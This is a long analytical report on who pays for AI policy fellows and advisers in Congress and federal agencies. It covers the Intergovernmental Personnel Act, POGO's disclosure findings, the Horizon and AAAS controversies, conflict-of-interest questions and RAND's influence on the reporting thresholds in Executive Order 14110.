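The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not provide for nonprofits to pay fellows in members' offices, although the Washington Examiner reported that it allows them to pay fellows working in Congress. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the head of a "Federal agency" arranges each assignment. That term includes executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices.

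The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the Act's list. A senator's office does not seem to fit that description, and the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), current to June 2026, repeat the statutory list without adding any agencies. The Act could therefore put a nonprofit's employee in the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, but apparently not on a senator's staff. Fellows in members' offices depend on the ethics exceptions instead.

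A separate law lets executive agencies lend their employees to congressional committees, but the House Ethics Committee notes that no comparable provision covers members' personal staffs.

Congress designed the Act mainly to strengthen state and local governments. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) recounts that federal agencies began using it to fill their own staffing gaps within about five years. In 2022, people on these assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation. The director of the White House's national AI office under President Biden was also on such an assignment.

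A nonprofit can take part only if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. The agency requesting an employee certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. The employee must already have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more.

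An agency pays a federal salary to people it gives a temporary appointment. Most people instead go on "detail" and stay on their home employer's payroll. Under the U.S. Code, the agency then owes them only the difference if their home salary is below the rate for the federal job. It may also reimburse the home employer for some or all of the salary.

OPM's guidance to agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, recommends that the organisation benefiting most from an assignment pay the larger share of the cost. By that logic, a nonprofit that pays the whole salary would be the main beneficiary, although OPM allows exceptions when an organisation can't afford its share. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment or to use the programme for career changes. That advice is hard to reconcile with a fellowship meant to move people into government careers.

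The conflict rules for assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are firmer than those in Congress. A federal criminal statute bars people on assignment from taking part in matters in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo from the government's ethics director to agencies, explains that the executive branch's ethics standards also apply to them in full. Because the statute covers only financial interests, a nonprofit's wish for a particular policy would not trigger it.

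These protections have not ended the argument. In January 2023, Senator Chuck Grassley began reviewing how agencies used the Act after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Cui and colleagues share some of his concerns about transparency, but argue that the government's only alternative is sometimes to go without the expertise.

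### POGO's search through the Senate's files

For its 2016 investigation, POGO examined all 2,014 fellowship forms held at the Senate Office of Public Records as of 22 April that year, which went back to 1988. One fellow can generate several forms, so the files covered hundreds of fellowships. The forms were not online, so anyone who wanted to read them had to visit the office.

POGO first reported that about 27 per cent of the forms did not name the source of pay and 24 per cent did not give the amount. Its 2018 follow-up gave 16 and 17 per cent for the same period. The later figures are safer to use. They refer specifically to report forms, so the difference may come from leaving out the agreements that fellows sign. Of 442 reports that arrived between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14 per cent lacked the source and 14 per cent lacked the amount.

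Missing forms were a bigger problem than incomplete ones. POGO compared the Senate's files with lists of former fellows that two organisations had published:

| Fellowship programme | Senate placements on the list | Filed at least one required form | Filed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| American Political Science Association, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

These programmes are respectable and have public lists, so ignorance of the rules is a more likely explanation than concealment. In the 2017–2018 fellowship year, only half of the 26 AAAS fellows in the Senate filed both forms, though this was better than before.

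POGO's most striking example of a long placement was Peter Winokur, who joined Senator Harry Reid's office in January 2001 and stayed for almost four years. IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that POGO describes as an industry group, paid him $120,000 a year, close to the most that a Senate employee could earn. He wrote legislation, met lobbyists and advised Reid, eventually as his energy and transportation adviser, and it is hard to see almost four years of this work as mainly educational.

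The evidence that Winokur's sponsor gained from it is weaker. He spent much of his time on the Energy Policy Act of 2002, and POGO pointed to similarities between the bill and IEEE-USA's policy positions. But Winokur wrote that Reid was already committed to renewable energy, and the bill never became law. Winokur was also unusual, since most of the fellows POGO reviewed stayed only a year and earned far less than permanent staff.

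A case from Tennessee involved a clearer financial interest. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. In 2015, while UT-Battelle was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year, Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on oversight of information technology spending. POGO did not show that the fellow worked on the exemption, though the fellow described co-writing legislation on science and energy.

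The American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 for a year as a fellow with the Senate energy committee. He wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on a major energy bill and its amendments. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that later became part of the bill. It told POGO that it kept an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows, and POGO did not accuse it of using Reinke to manipulate the legislation. Still, the case comes close to what the Senate's restriction seems meant to prevent.

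### Proposed reforms

POGO did not want to abolish fellowships, and its first request was that the House copy the Senate's reporting rule. *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members from POGO and five other groups, including the National Taxpayers Union, pointed out that members and staff already had to disclose travel that outsiders paid for. POGO also asked both chambers to put the forms online, and asked the Senate to train offices and check that they filed them.

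Stretton later also proposed a one-year ban on former fellows lobbying the office where they had served, and asked Congress to make sponsors disclose more. POGO had followed stricter rules itself when it ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend and host office, had fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and limited its conversations with them to employment matters. Stretton reported that these rules were not an undue burden, though the programme was small and short-lived.

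Congress appears to have adopted little of this. The House manual's section on fellows does not require public reporting or ban lobbying. The Senate Ethics Committee requires supervisors to report the payer and the amount, as it did before POGO's investigation, but its guidance does not mention online publication or require programmes to name their donors. The public can still find out who pays a House fellow only if the programme or the office volunteers the information.

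## The 2023–2024 press controversy over funded staff

Politico brought the question of who pays congressional fellows to a wide audience on 13 October 2023, when it published Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

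As the Senate worked out what to do about AI, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, relied mainly on three senators: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

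At least two of the fellows, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, appeared in photographs from a private Senate meeting with technology executives and AI researchers that September. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation". But Bordelon did not identify any text that a Horizon fellow had written. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy and that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said that his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

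Bordelon also wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner later wrote the same. However, the act does not seem to cover senators' offices.

### The AAAS cohort and the new lobbyists

On 3 December, Bordelon reported on another group of fellows, partly paid for by AI companies. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI and still advised Microsoft's chief executive. Over dinner in July 2023, Mundie told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that its next class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for the AI debate. Parikh agreed to a faster programme.

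In October, AAAS placed six "rapid response" AI fellows in the Senate. They went to Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Banking Committee. Five had PhDs and two had worked for large technology companies. Heinrich and Rounds now had fellows from both programmes.

AAAS said Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals had given the rest. Horizon contributed $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds". Mundie had approached friends at the companies and added a small amount of his own money. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted on its behalf. According to AAAS, the companies had no say in choosing fellows or offices. The arrangement was unusual for AAAS, whose regular fellowships took no money from the five companies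 that year. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before.

Mundie argued that people who want good policy should talk to those who build the technology. That is a good reason for a senator to invite an OpenAI engineer to a briefing, but a weaker one for OpenAI to help pay the senator's staff.

Some company sponsorship in the House was more visible. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had placed one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another "presented by" Facebook in the offices of two Democratic members. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought such sponsorship was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. He considered TechCongress and AAAS fellowships a useful stopgap. A Wyden aide called outside fellowships an essential way to recruit specialists, but said Wyden wanted Congress to pay for more of its own experts. Travis Moore told Bordelon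 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could.

Bordelon next covered lobbying, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (February 2024). The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year. Bordelon linked their funding to Open Philanthropy and to Lightspeed Grants, a funder backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to hold developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency.

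Critics told Bordelon that this lobbying was a smokescreen meant to head off regulation and competition. The competition argument deserves a proper test, but it makes little sense to say the group was trying to avoid regulation when it was asking for permits, liability and a power to halt projects. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the risks were still neglected.

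The two groups were also small. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people who lobbied on AI-related issues in 2023. It also counted 3,410 pairs of clients and lobbyists, up from 1,552 a year earlier. Lobbying is also easier to trace than a fellowship, because federal law requires regular public reports that name the client and the amount.

### Cruz's letters to four agencies

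In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote about the issue to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce and Transportation departments. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) broke the news on 9 July.

In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz began by asking who had done the work required by President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In April 2024, the White House announced that they had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that staff on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act had done some of the work. He cited Bordelon's October article for the concern that such staff served their funders. He also relied on a March 2024 New York Post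 article, which said that Moskovitz was using the Act to pay "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

Cruz asked the foundation to list everyone working there under the Act or a similar programme, with their offices, their AI work and the written agreement for each assignment. He also asked how many people it had hired for AI work since October 2023. He set a deadline of 15 July.

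These questions were reasonable, because agencies do not have to report the assignments to the government's personnel office and Congress therefore had no central list. The foundation had also asked for money for 1,630 such positions without saying which organisations the people would come from.

Cruz's conclusions went further than his evidence. His letter mentioned other ways to meet the deadlines, such as pausing projects and giving existing staff more duties. The National Science Foundation has long filled many of its posts through the Act, so the 1,630 positions are weak evidence about AI policy. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from inside. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* announced an inquiry into companies' funding of government salaries. But the two funders he named,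 Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were wealthy individuals with technology investments.

Schmidt and Moskovitz used similar methods, but Schmidt's investments gave him many more ways to profit from AI policy than Moskovitz is known to have had. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, listed Schmidt's stakes in several companies that sold or developed AI, including a military contractor. His philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the White House science office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt.

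### Did the funder's ties create a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton of POGO took a broad view of conflicts of interest, which included a funder's policy goals, and applied it to Horizon's fellows. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" and pointed to Open Philanthropy's connections with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The OpenAI connection was the weaker of the two. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but as a grant for safety work, according to its spokesperson, Mike Levine, so it received no shares. A year earlier, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The investment gave Altman a reason to want Asana to succeed but gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member.

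Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic were partly financial. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment round in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. As a co-founder, she presumably owned a large stake, so their household stood to gain if Anthropic did well.

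Moskovitz replied that he had invested in Anthropic for the same safety reasons that guided his giving, and that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Levine called it "misguided" to think that the funders or their grantees wanted to make money. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, that fellows disagreed about AI's dangers and that Horizon did not direct them to particular offices.

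Greed is an unlikely explanation. Bordelon put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion, so even if he had supplied the entire $124 million himself, it would have been less than 1 per cent of his wealth. But conflict-of-interest rules do not usually require proof of a bad motive. A fellow working on licensing could affect the value of a company in which the fellowship's main donor owned shares, whatever the donor intended to do with the proceeds.

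The Senate's main restriction applies to fellows whose pay comes "primarily" from a single company, individual or industry. Horizon described itself as independent by October 2023, but Good Ventures had given it more than Horizon spent in its first three years. A single couple was paying for most of the programme through the nonprofit. The rule may not require looking past the nonprofit to the people behind it, but if it does, the restriction would keep Horizon's Senate fellows away from issues related to Moskovitz's interests. A licensing law that covered Anthropic would seem to qualify even if "interests" meant only financial ones.

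The five companies that helped fund the AAAS cohort, by contrast, were in one industry and had an obvious financial interest in AI law, but their 35 per cent share of the funding is hardly "primarily". Counting Horizon's $150,000 as industry money would bring the total above half if the whole cohort cost less than $1 million, or about $167,000 per fellow, which is plausible. But a nonprofit's grant is AI industry money only on a very loose definition of "industry". Some of the individual donors may also have had technology fortunes, and AAAS did not give a full breakdown.

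Under the Senate's main wording, then, the fellowship with no corporate money is harder to defend. But if the Senate Ethics Committee's broader wording, which covers any outside funder, applied to every donor, none of the six AAAS fellows could have done the AI work AAAS sent them to do. The rule against even the appearance of a conflict is also awkward for AAAS. Stretton compared the AAAS programme to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee, and most people would probably see a conflict there even if the banks covered only a third of the cost.

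The conflict-of-interest charge is therefore stronger than Levine allowed, though Stretton overstated it by calling the fellows the industry's staffers. Nobody showed that a fellow had favoured Anthropic or any of the AAAS cohort's sponsors. Keeping Horizon's Senate fellows off bills that regulated Anthropic would have been a sensible precaution, but it would have removed them from much of the work senators wanted them for.

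### Did Open Philanthropy hide its role?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Venkatasubramanian called the arrangement "all kind of hidden", and the New York Post wrote in a March 2024 headline that effective altruists were "secretly" placing followers in the White House.

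Levine answered that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation.

The public record makes secrecy hard to believe. The programme was originally called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and Open Philanthropy's announcement listed congressional offices among the possible hosts. Open Philanthropy also published the size of the 2022 grant and the fellows' names and host organisations. On Horizon's own website, Bordelon found several of the placements and learned that Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI.

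Open Philanthropy's funding became less visible once Horizon took over, because the Senate's disclosure forms need to name only Horizon. Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer a question about how much of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy. Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", which Horizon did not provide and the Senate's rules did not require.

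Bordelon had better evidence about what the programme looked for in applicants. Both organisations denied screening people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects. The document also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, this language no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

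The two statements are compatible, since a biologist may care a great deal about preventing pandemics and still think that talk of AI causing human extinction is nonsense. Judging by this document alone, the denial holds up, at least if "screening" means testing people's conclusions.

Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum are harder to reconcile with it. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the first call for fellows, said the programme aimed to grow the community of people working where US policy overlapped with Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* said the organisers would largely look for three things. It listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks"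 first, ahead of fitness for policy work and technical expertise.

That is a form of screening, even if sceptics about extinction could pass it. Someone who thought Congress should concentrate on biased hiring software would reasonably have concluded from the post that the fellowship was not meant for them. Zwetsloot's description of Horizon in 2023 may still have been accurate, since the programme had become independent and changed its language. But the fellowship began with a preference for people who shared its donor's priorities, and neither Levine nor Zwetsloot acknowledged that in the answers Bordelon printed.

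### Did catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended the Senate's September meeting. She worried that attention to existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". Venkatasubramanian said that Congress has little time for technology, and that many people feel they "get one shot" before it moves on. Time spent on extinction would then leave less for discrimination.

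Levine replied that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. The offices with fellows mostly avoided the question by describing how they supervised staff.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced each sample for ideology and gender.

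One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The second and third studies also asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

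Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Participants in every group of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

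One result in the second study did point towards distraction. The existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

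But the experiments tested the public, and the critics were worried about legislators. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee chair who holds a hearing on biological weapons cannot use the same morning for one on facial recognition. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while a fellow may spend a year choosing which memos reach a senator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, similarly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question.

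Later federal action gives the critics little support. Biden's executive order, issued 17 days after Bordelon's October article, covered discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and workers as well as catastrophic risks. In 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. It has not passed the licensing law that Raji feared. Talk of extinction may have kept Congress from doing more about bias, but its usual difficulty in passing technology laws is a simpler explanation, since it also failed to pass broad privacy legislation in the years before such talk reached it.

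The critics had a stronger case about access. In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. But a fellow who works in a congressional office every day has far more access than a briefing of a few hours can provide. Raji told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy's network had far more money and was "much more coordinated" than her side. Catastrophic risks therefore have more staff to raise them, though senators can still care about civil rights too.

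### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Raji also argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the existing leaders. Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who could work on risky AI would favour the leading companies. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare start-ups and independent researchers who built less dangerous systems.

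They were thinking of different competitors. A start-up that sells a small medical model would never need a frontier licence, so Levine is right that the rule could give it a relative advantage. A start-up that wants to train a rival to OpenAI's best model would need one, and compliance would cost it more in proportion to its size. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was then earning revenue at a pace of $1.3 billion a year. If a licence cost $5 million a year in staff, tests and legal work, it would take about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a challenger earning $50 million.

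The figures for the licence and the challenger are invented, and the real effect would depend on how a law was written. A flat fee and a slow approval process would protect the leaders much more than a duty to publish a safety plan would. A licence would also cost little compared with training a frontier model, which is already too expensive for most companies.

The companies that were supposed to benefit from regulation disagreed about it. Altman asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". By the following year, several of the largest technology companies were spending money to prevent strict rules for advanced AI. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz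 among its members.

This charge also came from people who agreed on little else. Cruz accused the AI companies of having an "anti-competitive agenda", much as Raji had. But in the same letter he dismissed "algorithmic discrimination", one of the problems Raji most wanted Congress to address, as an alarmist phrase that officials used to justify policing AI. Raji thought the fellows threatened to divert regulation from its proper targets, while Cruz saw them as part of an effort to regulate too much.

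The charge is a serious argument against licensing but a weaker one about fellows, because a licensing plan would have the same effect on competition whether a Horizon fellow, a career aide or Blumenthal himself wrote it.

### What changed afterwards

The controversy did not lead the House or the Senate to require fellowship programmes to name their donors. Horizon's funding did broaden, at least nominally. In 2025, it told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum, as its fellows did. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, had given Horizon millions of dollars. Giving What We Can, an organisation with roots in effective altruism, gave it about $105,000 in 2024, according to Grantable.

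A wider group of donors could solve Horizon's conflict problem, since its fellows would fall outside the Senate's restriction if no single individual were their primary funder. But most of Horizon's income in 2024 came through donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't check whether this has happened. The use of these funds also makes Skaggs's complaint about disclosure harder to answer.

In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). With the transfer, he acted on a promise he had made to Politico two years earlier, and he could no longer profit personally from the shares. But a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company prospers, so a grantmaker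 that relies on that charity still has some interest in rules that affect Anthropic.

The Center for AI Policy, one of the lobbying groups that Bordelon had described as well funded, ran short of money. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum because the group had failed to get support from its traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days. Open Philanthropy and similar funders were evidently unwilling to fund every organisation that lobbied for strict AI laws.

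Press interest returned in the autumn of 2025, when the Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon and export controls. Its main ethics criticism was a comment Stretton had made to Politico two years earlier. In April 2026, the newspaper reported on new evidence, government documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act about Ben Buchanan. Buchanan was a Georgetown University professor who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Jason Matheny, its founding director, had joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

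Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that Buchanan's links to the think tank did not prove that its donors had dictated his views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

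The documents also showed that Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll while he worked at the White House, and that the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. This answered the question Cruz had put to the agencies, but only for Buchanan.

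## RAND and the reporting rules in the 2023 executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies instructions on AI under laws that Congress had already passed. Because it was not a statute, the next president could cancel it with a signature. Lawmakers later reused its compute threshold and reporting duties in their own bills.

It is also the best documented case of a think tank, RAND, supplying the government with text on AI safety. RAND is a nonprofit that began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces. It runs four federally funded research centres and does classified work, so officials were used to asking it for help long before its researchers wrote about frontier models.

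### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

RAND's chief executive in 2023 was Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In Senate testimony that March, Matheny (2023) listed his earlier government posts, including two in the Biden White House and one as director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding arm.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million the next month, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Matheny could spend the money as he chose, and he put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It knew his interests well, so it had little need to specify what RAND should find.

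RAND then received a gift for biosecurity, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Politico put it at $10 million in May 2023, while Open Philanthropy lists it at $14 million. RAND received another $10.5 million in October, the month of the executive order. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes that gift as a follow-up to April's, and some of it went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China, so its timing may not be connected to the order. At Open Philanthropy's listed amounts, the three gifts total $30 million.

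The funding continued after the press criticised it. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

### A private proposal and a public hearing

On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. As Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott wanted Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties".

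Alstott told the recipients that the document was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott had wanted discretion because the plan was unfinished. That explanation is believable, though less so given that Alstott sent the plan to 40 congressional aides.

The email shows how a think tank's reach differs from a fellow's. A think tank researcher can send the same proposal to 40 offices in a week without filing anything, while a fellow works for one office, which supervises the work and, in the Senate, has to report who pays the fellow.

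Alstott made his case in public on 19 September before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. Like Matheny, he had worked at IARPA and then in the Biden White House. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified beside him, so two of the three witnesses came from institutes that had received large sums from Open Philanthropy. The third, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, spoke about cheap drones, biological weapons and forged media.

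Alstott's main concern in his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), was biology. He wrote that existing models could already help people outside governments plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. This was a strong claim about the models of 2023, and he cited no experiment for it. He then recommended six federal actions, one of which used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

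The senators were receptive. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said afterwards that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was already frightened before the witnesses spoke. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript of the hearing, shows that he opened by listing ideas he had already heard, including expert testing before a model's release and controls on the flow of powerful chips. Alstott's contribution was to turn ideas of this kind into specific duties with numbers.

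### What companies had to report

The central term in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were enabling powerful cyberattacks, evading human control through deception, and making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

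An agency can't easily tell whether an unfinished model will have these abilities, so the order also set numerical thresholds. It told the Commerce Department to work out proper technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until then, the reporting duties applied to three things:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
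- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

The threshold of 10^26 operations, the best-known number in American AI policy, was therefore a stopgap. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second (the third threshold) would reach 10^26 operations (the first) in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training rarely reaches half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the smallest cluster covered by the third threshold would need roughly a month to train the smallest model covered by the first.

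Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

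The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had done related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power.

The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under a different power, American cloud companies would have to report when a foreigner rented computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, tied this requirement to an existing national emergency over foreign hacking.

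Under the reporting rules, a company that filed its reports could train and release any model without a licence. The duty to disclose test results did not itself require a company to run any particular test.

### Where the threshold came from and whom it reached

Alstott described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". The threshold would therefore have covered no model that existed when he testified, and was meant for the next generation of models.

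Clark (2024), the Anthropic co-founder mentioned earlier, converted the thresholds into dollars in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* A run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, and very few American companies had probably spent that much on one. Many had spent $10 million, enough for about 10^25 operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. Clark predicted that the European rule would cover far more companies than its drafters expected. The choice of threshold decided whether the duties fell on a handful of companies or on much of the industry.

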